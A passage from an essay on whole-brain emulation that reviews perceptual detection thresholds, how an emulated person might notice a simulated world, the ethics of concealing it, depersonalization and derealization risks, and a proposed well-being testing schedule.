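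Someone who sees no difference between the two options still chooses correctly half the time by luck. If a person detects the flaw in a fraction p of trials and guesses in the rest, the fraction they get right is c = p + (1 − p)/2. At a threshold of 75% correct, p is 0.5, so people detect the flaw about half the time. A designer who keeps every error just below this threshold should therefore still expect complaints.

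The shortest delay people are found to detect can vary several-fold with the test method. Penner and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment that asked people whether a scene was stable, yes or no. It found thresholds of 180 to 320 milliseconds, on top of the equipment's constant 120-millisecond delay. With a forced-choice test, the average threshold was 33.6 milliseconds among the 25 people whose threshold the researchers could measure. The other five could not reliably detect even 60 milliseconds.

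### The limits of sight, touch and hearing

Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2025), in *Resolution limit of the eye*, mounted a screen on a sliding rig so that they could vary its sharpness smoothly. The finest detail their 18 observers could see averaged 94 pixels per degree of the visual field, and some observers reached values as high as 120. The average limit was almost as high for red-green patterns (89) but much lower for yellow-violet ones (53). The display industry had for years assumed a limit of 60, based on the eye chart, where the strokes of the letters on the 20/20 line are a sixtieth of a degree wide. That figure was too low because healthy young people usually see better than 20/20.

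Limits for the other senses come from separate studies. Davis, Hsieh and Lee (2015) studied flicker, and Mills (1958) measured how far a sound must move before a listener can tell its direction has changed. Skedung and colleagues (2013) had people slide a finger over finely wrinkled surfaces and compare them with smooth ones. Steinicke, Bruder and colleagues (2010) studied redirected walking, in which a headset slightly turns or stretches the virtual scene as people walk, so that they can walk through a large virtual place in a small real room.

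| Flaw | What people can detect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse picture, centre of view | Up to 94 pixels per degree on average | Ashraf and colleagues |
| Coarse picture, 20 degrees from centre | Up to 22 pixels per degree for a typical person, 35 for the sharpest-eyed | Ashraf and colleagues |
| Flicker | Up to 50–90 flashes a second in even light; over 500 if the picture has fine, sharp edges | Davis and colleagues |
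| Picture lagging behind the head | 33.6 milliseconds if everything is virtual; 2.8 beside real objects | Penner and colleagues |
| Redirected walking | Real turns more than 49% larger or 20% smaller than the turn on view; straight paths bent into a circle of less than 22 metres' radius | Steinicke and colleagues |
| Touch | Wrinkles about 10 nanometres high | Skedung and colleagues |
| Sound direction | About 1 degree straight ahead, much more to the side | Mills |

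People are far more sensitive to a mismatch between two things in view than to an error that affects everything equally. This is why a delay of 2.8 milliseconds was visible when virtual spheres hovered over real posts. An emulated person would see only simulated objects, but a mismatch could still arise between them. If the body simulator moves a hand a few milliseconds before the environment simulator moves the cup it is holding, the cup may seem to slip. For headsets, Penner and colleagues suggest delaying the faster signal to match the slower one, and an emulation's designer could do the same.

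The limits for sight also assume an ordinary eye, whose lens blurs the image slightly. If a simulator skipped the lens and sent a perfectly focused image to the simulated retina, the person would see more sharply than they ever had and would notice coarse graphics more easily. *Sub-cone visual resolution by active, adaptive sampling in the human foveola* corrected this blur in 16 people, who could then make out details between 20.6 and 28.5 arcseconds wide. A degree contains 3,600 arcseconds, so a display would need roughly 126 to 175 pixels per degree to show them.

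### Visual Turing tests

A display passes a "visual Turing test" if people can't tell whether what they see is real or virtual. Jaloza (August 2025), writing for Meta in *Windows on the Future*, said that no existing virtual-reality system had passed.

Meta was then showing two prototypes that each came close to the limits of human vision in one respect. Tiramisu displays 90 pixels per degree, nearly the average limit, but its view is only 33 by 33 degrees. Boba 3 covers 180 by 120 degrees, about 96% of the human field of view, but displays only 30 pixels per degree. According to UploadVR, the cheaper headsets on sale reach about 25 pixels per degree, and one expensive model reaches 51 in the centre.

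The most careful test so far used a laboratory display the size of a workbench. March, Hammou and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying reality of ultra-realistic 3-D displays*, showed 23 people a real object and its virtual copy for two seconds each, and asked which looked more like a real scene. People chose the real object between 51% and 83% of the time, depending on the object and the lighting (2% to 65.3% after adjusting for lucky guesses). A compact disc with sharp lettering and a rainbow sheen was the hardest to copy. For the other three scenes, people chose correctly at most 68% of the time (35.3% adjusted).

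These results show that a display can come very close to reality under favourable conditions. The objects were small and still, and floated against a black background. A forehead rest kept people from moving to look round them. Asking people to find any difference at all would also have been a harder test for the display. In an earlier test by Zhong and colleagues, people had to pick the odd one out of three scenes, so they could use any visible flaw to identify the copy, even one that didn't look unreal. They still confused real and virtual in 44% of cases after adjustment, but the test used only one, very dim scene.

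An emulation has no screen or lenses, so the trade-off between sharpness and width of view would disappear, but other problems would remain. March and colleagues found colour particularly hard to copy, because a camera responds to light differently from the human eye. A virtual kitchen based on photographs of the emulated person's own kitchen would have the same colour errors, and that person would be the most likely to notice them.

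### The arm that changed length

Sandberg and Bostrom argue that a simulated environment can be fairly inaccurate and still be convincing, because people accept a 20% change in the length of objects when they aren't paying direct attention and a 3% change when they are. They cite Harrison, Rensink and van de Panne (2004). *Obscuring Length Changes During Animated Motion* tested only whether viewers noticed length changes in the links of an animated jointed figure, which is a much narrower case than objects in general.

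The viewers, many of them psychology students, didn't know the purpose of the study. They watched a screen showing two jointed lines that the experimenters described as a person's arm seen from above. The hand moved in a circle while one or both parts of the arm changed length.

| What the viewer was doing | Smallest change they could reliably detect |
|---|---|
| Watching for a kind of change they had learned to expect | 2.7% |
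| Watching for changes that varied from trial to trial | 5.6% |
| Counting how often the hand reversed, while the arm grew | 6.9% |
| Counting how often the hand reversed, while the arm shrank | 19.7% |
| Counting the reversals of a faint object elsewhere, while the arm grew | 17.6% |
| Counting the reversals of a faint object elsewhere, while the arm shrank | 23.3% |

The 3% figure is sound and close to the 2.9% difference that people can detect between two lines on paper. The 20% figure applies to an arm that shrinks gradually over four seconds while the viewer is busy counting. When the arm grew, people could detect changes less than half that size. Harrison and colleagues found the same pattern in another 34 viewers (8.0% for growing, 18.4% for shrinking). They advised animators never to exceed 20%, even for a character nobody is paying attention to.

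All these viewers knew that the arm would change, since they had to report how, so someone who suspects nothing might miss even more. *The biggest misconception about vision* (Valich, 2026) describes a well-known experiment in which many people counting basketball passes failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game.

However, a line drawing may hide changes that a solid body would reveal. *Perception of Human Motion with Different Geometric Models* (Hodgins, O'Brien and Tumblin, 1998) found that viewers noticed changes in movement better on a solid figure than on a stick figure. Changes to a person's own arm are even harder to hide. If a 60-centimetre arm shrank by a fifth, the hand would stop 12 centimetres short of a cup the person reached for. The 20% allowance might be acceptable for a stranger across a virtual street, but not for the person's own limbs or for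 furniture they use every day.

### Why a resident would notice more

People in laboratory studies look at something unfamiliar for only a few seconds. An emulated person would see the same staircase thousands of times, and could gradually accumulate evidence of flaws far too subtle to notice in a single viewing.

Psychologists measure how well a person can tell a flawed scene from a sound one with a number called d′ ("d-prime"). It is the average difference between the impressions the two kinds of scene make, divided by how much those impressions vary at random. If flawed and sound scenes are equally likely and the person favours neither answer, the proportion of correct answers is Φ(d′/2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

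A person can detect a flaw over many looks that she would probably miss in one. Suppose an emulated woman has to judge whether a tree's shadow lags slightly behind its branches. If her d′, which measures how well she can tell the two cases apart, is 0.2 for a single look, she would be right with probability Φ(0.1), or 54%, and most experimenters would class the flaw as invisible. If she combines n independent looks, the signal grows in proportion to n but the noise only in proportion to √n, so her d′ grows by a factor of √n. After 100 looks it is 0.2 × √100 = 2.0, and she would be right with probability Φ(1), or 84%. If she passes the tree five times a day and looks once each time, she would reach 100 looks in 20 days.

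Real looks are never fully independent. If the same awkward angle misleads her every time, so that the errors in any two looks have a correlation of 0.1, her d′ after 100 looks is only about 0.6. She would be right 62% of the time, and more looks from the same window would hardly help. But she could go outside, look from the other side, or ask a friend. She also wouldn't keep a perfect tally of her impressions, so the calculation shows what a patient observer could achieve rather than what most people would.

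People can also detect smaller flaws when they expect them. Detection thresholds in the arm experiment fell by about half when people knew what kind of change to look for, although those viewers also saw the arm for longer. After noticing one late shadow, an emulated person would probably look for others.

Familiarity can also make flaws harder to notice. People with new glasses may see the floor curve, then stop noticing within days. They might likewise stop noticing a steady distortion in a virtual world, while an occasional one would keep attracting their attention. Practice doesn't improve detection of every flaw. In *Perceptibility of Jitter in Augmented Reality Head-Mounted Displays*, people sometimes saw virtual objects jitter by less than the width of a pixel, but those with more headset experience were no better at detecting the jitter.

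### Testing the world from inside

An emulated person can also test the world for flaws. Suppose operators have hidden from a physicist that she is emulated, and she begins to suspect it. Her own body would be the easiest thing to test first. In the minimal body simulator described earlier, the bladder always signals that it is empty, so she would never need a toilet and would probably confirm her suspicion by the first evening.

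If the body were complete, she could test the physics. A pendulum a metre long takes about two seconds to swing back and forth. If the physics engine runs one part in a thousand slower when the computer is busy, each swing takes two milliseconds longer, which she can't see. After a thousand swings, or about half an hour, the delay adds up to two seconds, which she could measure with a wristwatch, provided the watch didn't slow down as well.

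The program can make a simulated watch display the correct time, and a thermometer display whatever temperature a textbook predicts, without either instrument measuring anything. Homemade instruments are harder to fake. If an emulated person fills a thin glass tube with coloured water and warms it, the water has to expand and climb the tube, and a physics engine made for games is unlikely to simulate that expansion.

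*Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (Bostrom, 2003) argues that a simulator could leave out microscopic detail until someone is about to observe it, then fill in something plausible. If someone puts onion skin under a microscope, the program can draw onion cells, and the observer usually has no way to check them against the rest of the microscopic world. Bostrom's main exception is a computer, because its results depend on countless tiny parts and people can check them. An environment simulator could solve this by running real software on the simulated computer. Yeast is harder to simulate consistently, because the cells under the microscope, the gas in the dough and the height of the loaf all have to agree.

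If a simulator renders whatever a person observes, it can leave out the inside of a wall, a room nobody has entered, or fine detail away from the centre of gaze without the person noticing. According to Ashraf and colleagues, the average limit for seeing black-and-white detail falls from 94 pixels per degree at the centre of gaze to about 41 pixels per degree at ten degrees from it. Drawing a view of 180 by 120 degrees at 94 pixels per degree would take about 191 million pixels. Keeping full detail within ten degrees of the gaze in each direction and using 41 pixels per degree everywhere else would take about 39 million, a fifth as many. Headsets already do something similar by tracking the eyes. An emulation's simulator would receive the commands to the eye muscles before the eyes moved, so it could have the detail ready in time.

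A person can detect when the simulator fails to keep track of what happened while nobody was looking. A candle left burning should be shorter an hour later, milk should have turned sour after a week, and a scratch on the table should still be there. The simulator can calculate the candle's new length when someone returns, and it can use a fixed formula to produce the same wood grain every time, but it has to store everything people have changed. If it loses any of these changes, people can discover the error by checking a diary or old sketches, especially if two of them keep records separately and compare them later.

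None of this would strictly prove to her whether she is in a simulation. If she finds no flaws, she may still be in a good simulation. If she sees a candle grow longer, she may be hallucinating or misremembering, or the scan of her brain may be faulty. A written record and a second witness would make those explanations less likely. A few impossible events that she could reproduce would then be enough to convince someone who remembers booking a brain scan.

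### Noticing a flaw and being harmed by it

A flaw that everyone notices can be harmless. Users of virtual reality feel present in places they know aren't real, and cartoonish trees don't normally distress them. An emulated person who knows their world is simulated could also live comfortably with grass that looks painted.

A flaw that nobody notices can still do harm. Levulis and Guan's group at Meta reported in *Subthreshold Jitter in VR Can Induce Visual Discomfort* (2025) that jitter too slight to detect can make people uncomfortable. An emulated person could feel such discomfort for hours every day without knowing the cause.

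Delay can also affect people's performance without affecting what they report. Penner and colleagues built a headset that showed wearers the real room through cameras, with a delay as short as two milliseconds, and threw balls for them to catch. People caught best at two milliseconds, but they did not consistently rate that delay above 14.3 milliseconds. They ranked both above 23 and 29 milliseconds. Each person's measured thresholds also did not predict which delays that person found acceptable. A designer therefore needs to measure comfort and performance directly, even for flaws the emulated person can't see.

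### Telling the person the truth

Operators might want to hide the truth because they fear the news would be a shock, or because they want to test how the person behaves when they believe their surroundings are real. The second reason has some merit. In Orne and Scheibe's experiment, students who expected strange symptoms developed them in an ordinary room. A person who hears that emulation might drive them mad could likewise become anxious just from hearing it.

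Concealing the simulation from the person makes the designer's job far harder. A simulator only has to be comfortable and consistent for someone who knows about it. To keep the secret, it also has to remain convincing when the person experiments with pendulums, checks old diaries and looks at the same things repeatedly over years, and the simulated body has to include digestion, colds and everything else that could otherwise have been left out. One bad error could reveal both the simulation and the lie, giving the person good reason to doubt everything else the operators had told them.

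Bostrom suggests that if someone noticed an anomaly, the director of a simulation could edit that person's brain, or go back a few seconds and run events again without the error. He was discussing what a far more advanced civilization could do, not recommending it as a way to treat people. Early operators probably couldn't do the editing. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that engineers could emulate a brain without understanding how it works as a whole, and such engineers wouldn't know how to find the memory of the anomaly and remove it cleanly.

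Rewinding would be easy because the supervising program already keeps backups, but it would erase everything else the person had thought and felt since the backup. If the person had noticed the error because it frightened them, the operators would lose the best evidence that something was wrong. Repeated editing or rewinding would also select for a person who never notices problems, which is a bad quality in anyone whose judgement others rely on.

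The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows researchers to deceive volunteers only if the study can't be done otherwise and they don't expect it to cause severe distress. The researchers must also explain the deception as early as they can. An hour-long test might meet those conditions if the original person had agreed to it before the scan, but deceiving someone for years would not. Explaining the deception at the end of a test also does little good if the operators then restart the person from a state saved before the explanation.

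Someone the person knows should therefore tell them soon after they wake that they live in a simulation, in a calm room without alarming equipment. The person can choose the details before the scan, including whether they want a few quiet minutes first. Once they know, they can also report faults, such as a shadow that lags behind the object casting it, so that engineers can fix them.

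## Depersonalization and derealization as the likely form of failure

A person with derealization may feel that their own kitchen is unreal, even though they know that it is real. Depersonalization is a similar feeling of being detached from one's own body, thoughts or emotions. Knowing that a world is simulated doesn't have to produce either feeling, and a person can still feel at home there. But disturbed signals from the body can bring on both, so they are likely forms of harm from a poor body simulator.

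### The disorder

People with depersonalization often say that they feel like a robot, or as if they are watching themselves from outside. In derealization, the surroundings look dreamlike, as if seen through fog. Most patients also feel emotions less strongly. *Emotional Experience and Awareness of Self* notes that it is very rare for a patient to meet the criteria without describing this loss of feeling.

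DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, sets five conditions for diagnosing depersonalization-derealization disorder. The person has persistent or recurring feelings of depersonalization or derealization. Their reality testing stays intact, meaning they know the feeling is only a feeling. The feelings cause serious distress or interfere with the person's life. No drug or other medical condition accounts for them, and no other mental disorder explains them better.

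Two of these conditions need rethinking for an emulation. A living man with intact reality testing may say that his wife seems like an actress, but he doesn't believe that an actress has replaced her. An emulated woman who says that her kitchen isn't real is right, so a psychiatrist would have to ask whether it feels stranger than it did last week. If late balance signals caused the feeling, that would resemble a medical cause, so strictly speaking she would have the symptoms without the disorder. Engineers might be able to cure her by correcting the signals.

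Brief episodes of depersonalization or derealization are common, especially during a shock. About 70% of people have one at some point in their lives, according to the review *Depersonalization-Derealization Disorder*. The disorder itself affects around 1% of the population and about 20% of people who use mental health services, according to *Cognitive Behaviour Therapy for Depersonalisation Derealisation Disorder (CBT-f-DDD)*. *Potential Targets for Noninvasive Brain Stimulation on Depersonalization-Derealization Disorder* reports that it usually begins between the ages of 15 and 19 and that patients wait 7 to 12 years for a diagnosis. Some people who volunteer for emulation will therefore already have the disorder without knowing its name, and an accurate emulation would have it too.

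The disorder often lasts for years, and no treatment works reliably. *Evidence-based treatment for Depersonalisation-derealisation Disorder (DPRD)*, a review of randomized trials up to August 2012, found only four. The epilepsy drug lamotrigine helped in one trial and failed in another. Neither the antidepressant fluoxetine nor biofeedback did clearly better than the comparison treatment.

### What might cause it

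In 1998 the psychiatrists Mauricio Sierra and German Berrios proposed that depersonalization is an emergency response to fear. When anxiety becomes too strong, the prefrontal cortex suppresses the areas that give perceptions their emotional tone. The person stays alert but feels almost nothing, and a street that stirs no feeling may look like a film set. The response might help a driver whose car is skidding, but in some people it doesn't switch off.

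In a small 2001 brain-scan study that fits this account, Mary Phillips and her colleagues showed disgusting pictures to six patients. The patients' insula responded less than in healthy people, and part of their right prefrontal cortex responded more. Jay, Nestler and colleagues later gave seven patients up to 20 sessions of slow magnetic pulses, which usually reduce brain activity, over the right prefrontal cortex (*Ventrolateral prefrontal cortex repetitive transcranial magnetic stimulation*, 2016). Symptom scores fell by 44% on average, but nobody received a sham treatment, so some of the improvement may have been a placebo effect.

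If Sierra and Berrios are right, detachment depends mostly on how frightened the emulated person is. A missing heartbeat would cause detachment only if it alarmed them, and someone terrified of being a copy could become detached even in a perfect body. Repairing the body might not end the symptoms, because the brain itself would be suppressing the person's feelings.

Lopez (2013), in *A neuroscientific account of how vestibular disorders impair bodily self-consciousness*, instead suggests that a damaged inner ear sends signals that conflict with sight and touch in the brain areas that combine them, making the person's perception of their body incoherent. On this account, a late or contradictory signal should do more harm than a missing one, which the brain can learn to ignore. Symptoms should start soon after the fault, even in a calm person, and fade once engineers correct it.

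Anil Seth has suggested that failed predictions of the body's inner signals, such as those from the heart and lungs, make people feel unreal. If so, a person whose simulated heart didn't respond to fear could feel detached even if their balance and touch were perfect.

The evidence for that is weak. If patients' brains handle inner signals badly, we might expect the patients to have trouble feeling their heartbeat. But in *Striking Discrepancy of Anomalous Body Experiences with Normal Interoceptive Accuracy* (Michal, Reuchlein and colleagues, 2014), 24 patients did about as well as 26 healthy people on two heartbeat tasks. *Disconnected* (Schäflein, Sattel and colleagues, 2018) did find a deficit in 18 patients, but it covered dissociative disorders in general and relied on heartbeat counting, where people can easily guess the answer. The single patient in *How Do You Feel when You Can't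 Feel Your Body?* also did badly. The 2014 study is the best of these because it used two tasks and studied depersonalization specifically. It doesn't refute Seth, because a brain could detect each heartbeat and still predict the next one poorly.

### Disturbing the inner ear

The best causal evidence comes from research on balance. In *Depersonalisation/derealisation symptoms in vestibular disease* (2006), Yen Pik Sang, Jáuregui-Renaud and colleagues asked 50 patients with inner-ear disorders but no psychiatric history, and 50 healthy people of similar age, about 28 symptoms. They then ran warm and cool water into the ears of 20 other healthy people and 20 of the patients. This procedure, called caloric stimulation, makes the fluid in a semicircular canal move as if the head were turning, while the person lies still.

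| Symptom | Healthy people, at any time | Patients, since their first vertigo | Healthy people before the water test | Healthy people during the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surroundings seem strange and unreal | 8% | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| Body feels strange or different | 10% | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| Detached from surroundings | 14% | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Detached from body | 6% | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| "Spaced out" | 4% | 48% | 10% | 40% |
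| Emotions feel numb | 10% | 24% | 10% | 10% |

A false balance signal made half of these healthy volunteers feel detached from their surroundings within minutes. The dim, quiet room was probably not the cause, because four patients whose inner ears had both stopped working took the same test and reported almost no symptoms. But the volunteers had filled in the same list of symptoms earlier, so they could have guessed what the researchers were interested in.

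The last row of the table is a reason not to read too much into the others. Loss of feeling is central to the disorder, but the water test did not produce it, and the difference between patients and healthy people could be due to chance. False balance signals seem to cause feelings of strangeness and detachment but not the full disorder.

Sudden changes seem to do more harm than slow ones. Patients with recent balance trouble averaged 25 points on the symptom list, compared with nine for those without it. Four patients with slow-growing tumours on the balance nerve scored no more than 12, probably because their brains had time to adapt. *Anxiety Changes Depersonalization and Derealization Symptoms in Vestibular Patients* describes symptoms that decrease in the months after a sudden loss of balance function on one side. An emulated person would be more like the patients with sudden loss, because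 every signal would change at the moment of waking.

The effect of permanently losing vestibular signals is less clear. Yen Pik Sang and colleagues found the highest depersonalization and derealization scores, 36 on average, in people who had lost vestibular function on both sides. *Depersonalisation/derealisation symptoms and updating orientation in patients with vestibular disease* (2008) found the same pattern. In that study, researchers turned people in a chair and asked which wall or corner they were facing. Patients who made larger errors tended to have more symptoms, though the errors accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in scores.

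*Anchoring the Self to the Body in Bilateral Vestibular Failure*, however, found no sign that long-term vestibular loss weakens the connection between self and body. Its 23 patients reported feeling as close to their bodies as 23 healthy people did, and they read letters traced on their foreheads from their own point of view just as often. The two sets of results may be compatible, since a person can feel spaced out and disoriented without feeling outside their body.

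Anxiety probably helps turn disorientation into a feeling of unreality. *How vestibular dysfunction transforms into symptoms of depersonalization and derealization?* (2022) compared people who had lost inner-ear function with people with Machado-Joseph disease, an inherited brain disorder that also disturbs balance. Both groups were disoriented, but only the first had raised panic anxiety and symptoms of unreality. Anxiety may explain the difference, which would fit Sierra and Berrios's account. But the people with Machado-Joseph disease also had a working saccule, one of the two otolith organs, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations. A designer should therefore get the signals for gravity and tilt right and keep the first day calm.

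Two studies of amputees found that stimulating the balance organs had opposite effects. In *Stimulation of the Semicircular Canals or the Utricles by Clinical Tests*, 81% of a group with phantom limb pain said that their body felt strange, and 44% felt detached from their surroundings. After caloric stimulation, those shares fell to 53% and 16%. In *Vestibular Versus Cochlear Stimulation on the Relief of Phantom Pain*, however, the same kind of stimulation raised the symptom scores of 125 people who had lost fingers. Balance signals clearly affect how the body feels, but the direction of the effect seems to depend on the person's existing state.

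Visual noise may be another cause of depersonalization and derealization. People with visual snow syndrome constantly see tiny flickering dots, like television static. In *The Psychiatric Symptomology of Visual Snow Syndrome*, nearly 45% of them reported having experienced depersonalization and about 30% derealization. This is only a correlation, and the same change in the brain could cause both the dots and the detachment. Still, it is one more reason not to fill a sensory channel with noise.

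### After the headset comes off

Virtual reality can also produce mild symptoms in healthy people. *VR and Reality Dissociation*, a page on Brown University's VR wiki, describes an experiment by Frederick Aardema and colleagues (2010) in which 30 people reported more dissociation after using virtual reality than before. They also felt less present in the real world.

van Heugten-van der Kloet, Cosgrave and colleagues (2018), in *Out-of-body experience in virtual reality induces acute dissociation*, used a stronger illusion. They sat 25 visitors to a museum in front of a camera and showed them the video in a headset, so that each saw themselves from three metres away. One experimenter touched the visitor's shoulder while another touched a point just below the camera. After at most five minutes, average dissociation had risen from 0.19 to 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 4. "Do you feel disconnected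 from your own body?" rose from 0.12 to 1.00.

Those numbers are small, since a score of 4 means "extremely". The study also had no comparison group, and the researchers admit that its purpose was easy to guess. They asked participants whether they felt as if they were looking at things from outside their body. The video had just shown participants that view, so those who agreed may have been accurately describing what they saw.

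PsyPost's *Virtual reality can induce mild and transient symptoms of depersonalization and derealization* (2022) reports a better experiment, in which Carina Peckmann and colleagues randomly assigned healthy people to play a game in a headset or on an ordinary screen. The headset produced more symptoms, but they were mild and did not last. The researchers tested only one game and included nobody who was already anxious or at risk of psychosis.

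Most of these symptoms seem to fade within hours. In *Virtual reality training of lucid dreaming*, several people who were new to headsets felt mildly or moderately dissociated, typically for one to two hours after playing. Barreda-Ángeles and Hartmann surveyed 754 users for *Experiences of Depersonalization/Derealization Among Users of Virtual Reality Applications* and found no linear relationship between symptoms and how much time users had spent in virtual reality over the previous six months. This is mildly reassuring, although people who felt unreal after using headsets may have stopped using them and so missed the survey.

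These studies mostly measured how people felt after returning to the real world. Some of the strangeness may come from the switch, as when someone steps off a boat and the ground seems to move. An emulated person would make a similar switch on waking, and again whenever someone replaced their surroundings or body. If the switch causes the symptoms, frequent changes could do more harm than staying in one imperfect world.

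### Would an emulated person feel unreal?

Depersonalization and derealization are reasonable to expect because quite different disturbances produce them. False balance signals cause them, and seeing one's body from the wrong place probably does too. The symptoms can appear within minutes, and they affect people with no psychiatric history. A new emulation could have several such faults at once, as well as good reason to be afraid.

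The evidence against expecting depersonalization comes from people who have lived with altered bodily signals for years. Neither Ian Waterman nor GL is known to have become chronically depersonalized. Two cases can't rule out a moderate risk, but they suggest that a person can lose most of the feeling in their body without feeling persistently unreal.

The long-lasting disorder usually begins in other ways. Daphne Simeon, who studied it in New York, found that the most common immediate triggers were severe stress, depression, panic, and drugs such as marijuana. *Co-occurrence of dissociation and anxiety and depressive disorders in adults* cites two large groups of patients in which 41% and 43% also had an anxiety disorder. Childhood trauma may matter less than people often assume. Patients reported less of it than people with depression did in Michal, Adler and colleagues' *A case series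 of 223 patients with depersonalization-derealization syndrome* (2016).

An emulated person with badly timed signals will probably feel unreal for a while, but there is no good evidence that this would turn into depersonalization-derealization disorder. Worry could keep the feeling going, because someone who feels detached may fear that they are going mad, which makes them more anxious and therefore more detached. A living person can at least tell themselves that their brain is sound, but an emulated person might think that the scan had failed and that they would never feel real again.

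It would help an emulated woman who feels unreal to hear that the feeling is common and usually passes, if that is true. Meanwhile, engineers should check the timing of her balance signals. If they find a fault and repair it, her symptoms ought to ease within hours. If she still feels unreal weeks later in a body that passes every test, she may need psychiatric care more than further engineering work.

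### Other ways a mind could fail

A faulty body or an empty world could also cause different problems, and their timing should help tell them apart. The times in the table are estimates based on people with living bodies.

| Failure | Likely cause | When it might start | How others would find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling unreal or detached | Late or conflicting signals, fear | Minutes to hours | The person says so, unless they are afraid of sounding mad |
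| Hallucinations | Missing or patternless sight or sound | Hours to days | The environment simulator has no record of what the person saw |
| Phantom pain | A silent or noisy limb channel, errors in the spinal cord model | An hour or so for a phantom limb, unknown for pain | The person complains of pain in a particular place |
| Depression | Isolation, monotony, too strong an immune signal | Weeks to months; days for an immune signal | The person withdraws and loses interest in things |
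| Blunted feeling | A heart that doesn't react, missing hormone effects in the brain model | Unknown, perhaps gradually | Old friends notice, or nobody does |

Hallucinations and phantom pain should be fairly easy to prevent, because both depend largely on missing or noisy input that a designer can replace. Depression is harder, since one Mars-500 crew member had symptoms despite a healthy body and accurate senses. Over years, depression may therefore be more likely than depersonalization, even in an excellent simulated body.

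Blunted feeling overlaps with depersonalization, but it could also occur alone. People with depersonalization usually find their numbness disturbing and complain about it. But an emulated person whose feelings faded slowly, because their heart never sped up and their hormones never changed, might not notice the change or complain about it.

### What happens to judgement

People with depersonalization can usually still reason. In 2000 Orna Guralnik, Simeon and colleagues tested 15 patients and 15 healthy people of similar intelligence. The patients did worse on some tests of attention, short-term memory and spatial reasoning. An emulated scientist with these problems might still solve a puzzle in front of her but lose track of a long argument or miss something a colleague had just told her.

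An emulated woman who feels detached might still be able to judge particular objects. *Lifting the veil* found that people with derealization could judge how real individual images looked, even though their experience as a whole felt unreal. If she reports that a shadow lags behind its branch, engineers should therefore check the shadow before attributing the report to her state of mind.

Her concern for other people is more doubtful. The patient in *How Do You Feel when You Can't Feel Your Body?* had trouble with affective empathy, the ability to respond emotionally to what others feel. One patient is weak evidence, but the finding isn't surprising because dulled emotion is very common in this disorder.

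Nobody seems to have tested the moral decisions of people with depersonalization, so the evidence comes from other people with weak emotional reactions. Psychologists often ask whether it is right to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five others. Most people say no, though most would divert the trolley onto a track where it would kill one person. *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment* found that people who feel less concern for others are more willing to sacrifice the man. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* reports a similar link in people who have trouble recognizing their own feelings, and notes that some patients with frontal brain damage are also more willing to sacrifice him.

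*Effect of subclinical depression on moral judgment dilemmas* measured reluctance to harm someone separately from the wish to produce the best outcome. People with severe depressive symptoms were less reluctant to cause harm, but their wish for the best outcome was about the same as other people's. If detachment has a similar effect, an emulated scientist might accept harm to others more easily without caring any more about the people the harm was supposed to help. She could defend her choices with good arguments, and her colleagues might mistake the change for clearer thinking.

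This is a guess, because it extrapolates from one kind of numbness to another. People with depersonalization often miss their feelings badly, which suggests that they still care about other people. Answers to hypothetical trolley problems are also a poor guide to what people would do. But unlike these patients, an emulated person might live among some characters run by software. If everyone felt unreal to her, she could easily start treating real people the way she treats those characters.

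## Measuring whether an emulated person is well

An emulated scientist who feels detached can still solve puzzles, defend her choices and tell visitors that she is fine. Finding out how she really feels will take tests that nobody has yet designed for emulated people. Zanichelli and colleagues write that brain emulation lacks standardized criteria even for judging whether a model works. They want stricter tests of how a model behaves in a body and responds to controlled disturbances, but an emulated person could pass those and still be miserable. For now, testers would have to borrow tests from psychiatry and virtual-reality research, and compare each person's results with those from before the scan.

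### A schedule that starts before the scan

The original person is the standard for what counts as normal. Current methods of mapping a brain's wiring require slicing it after death, so nobody could go back for a measurement they had forgotten. One baseline session isn't enough, because the person may be tired that day or worried about the scan. Several sessions spread over months would show how much their scores normally vary. A workable schedule, measured by the person's own clock, would be:

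1. Before the scan, hold at least six sessions with the questionnaires described below, tests of reasoning and mood, moral dilemmas, brain recordings and a filmed conversation with a friend. Hold two of them in a headset, using the virtual body the person will wake up in, because questions about a virtual body make no sense without one.
2. In the first ten minutes after start-up, ask only whether the person is in pain, is frightened and can feel their hands.
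3. During the first day, repeat a very short dissociation questionnaire every hour, alongside the tests of balance and reaching.
4. Every day for two weeks, add questions about the body, mood and sleep.
5. After a month, and then monthly for the first year, repeat the baseline questionnaires and reasoning tests.
6. Every year after that, repeat the whole baseline, including the filmed conversation.

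Testers should use the same neutral wording each time, because suggestive instructions can produce symptoms by themselves, as they did in Orne and Scheibe's experiment.

### Questions about the body and surroundings

*Construction of a Validated Virtual Embodiment Questionnaire* (Roth and Latoschik, 2019) presents 12 statements that people rate from 1 to 7. Four are about ownership ("It felt like the virtual body was my body"), four about agency, and four about whether one's own body seems to have changed in shape, weight, height or width. In one test, 22 students watched a virtual body copy their movements after total delays of about 90, 207 or 353 milliseconds. Ownership and agency scores were lowest at the longest delay, while a questionnaire adapted from rubber-hand research showed no clear difference. The new questionnaire might therefore help detect when an emulated person's simulated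 body responds too slowly. But nearly everyone in the validation studies was a student of about 21 who had spent a few minutes in a virtual body.

In *Avatar Embodiment. A Standardized Questionnaire*, Peck and Gonzalez-Franco (2021) used 443 completed questionnaires from nine experiments to cut 25 statements to 16. Their version has a broader base but suits an emulation less well. Four of the statements refer to a "real" body separate from the virtual one, and another is about wearing different clothes from those worn to the laboratory. Agreeing with "I felt out of my body" raises the embodiment score, presumably because a headset user who feels that way feels located in the virtual body, but in an emulated person the same feeling would be a symptom.

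Peck and Gonzalez-Franco also dropped several statements that drew unreliable answers, including two saying that the virtual body seemed to be someone else or to move by itself. Testers should restore those two, because an emulated person who agreed with either would need help. A sensible questionnaire would combine them with Roth and Latoschik's eight statements on ownership and agency. Such ratings are often doubted because volunteers may report what they expect to feel. Comparing a person's answers with their own earlier ones reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

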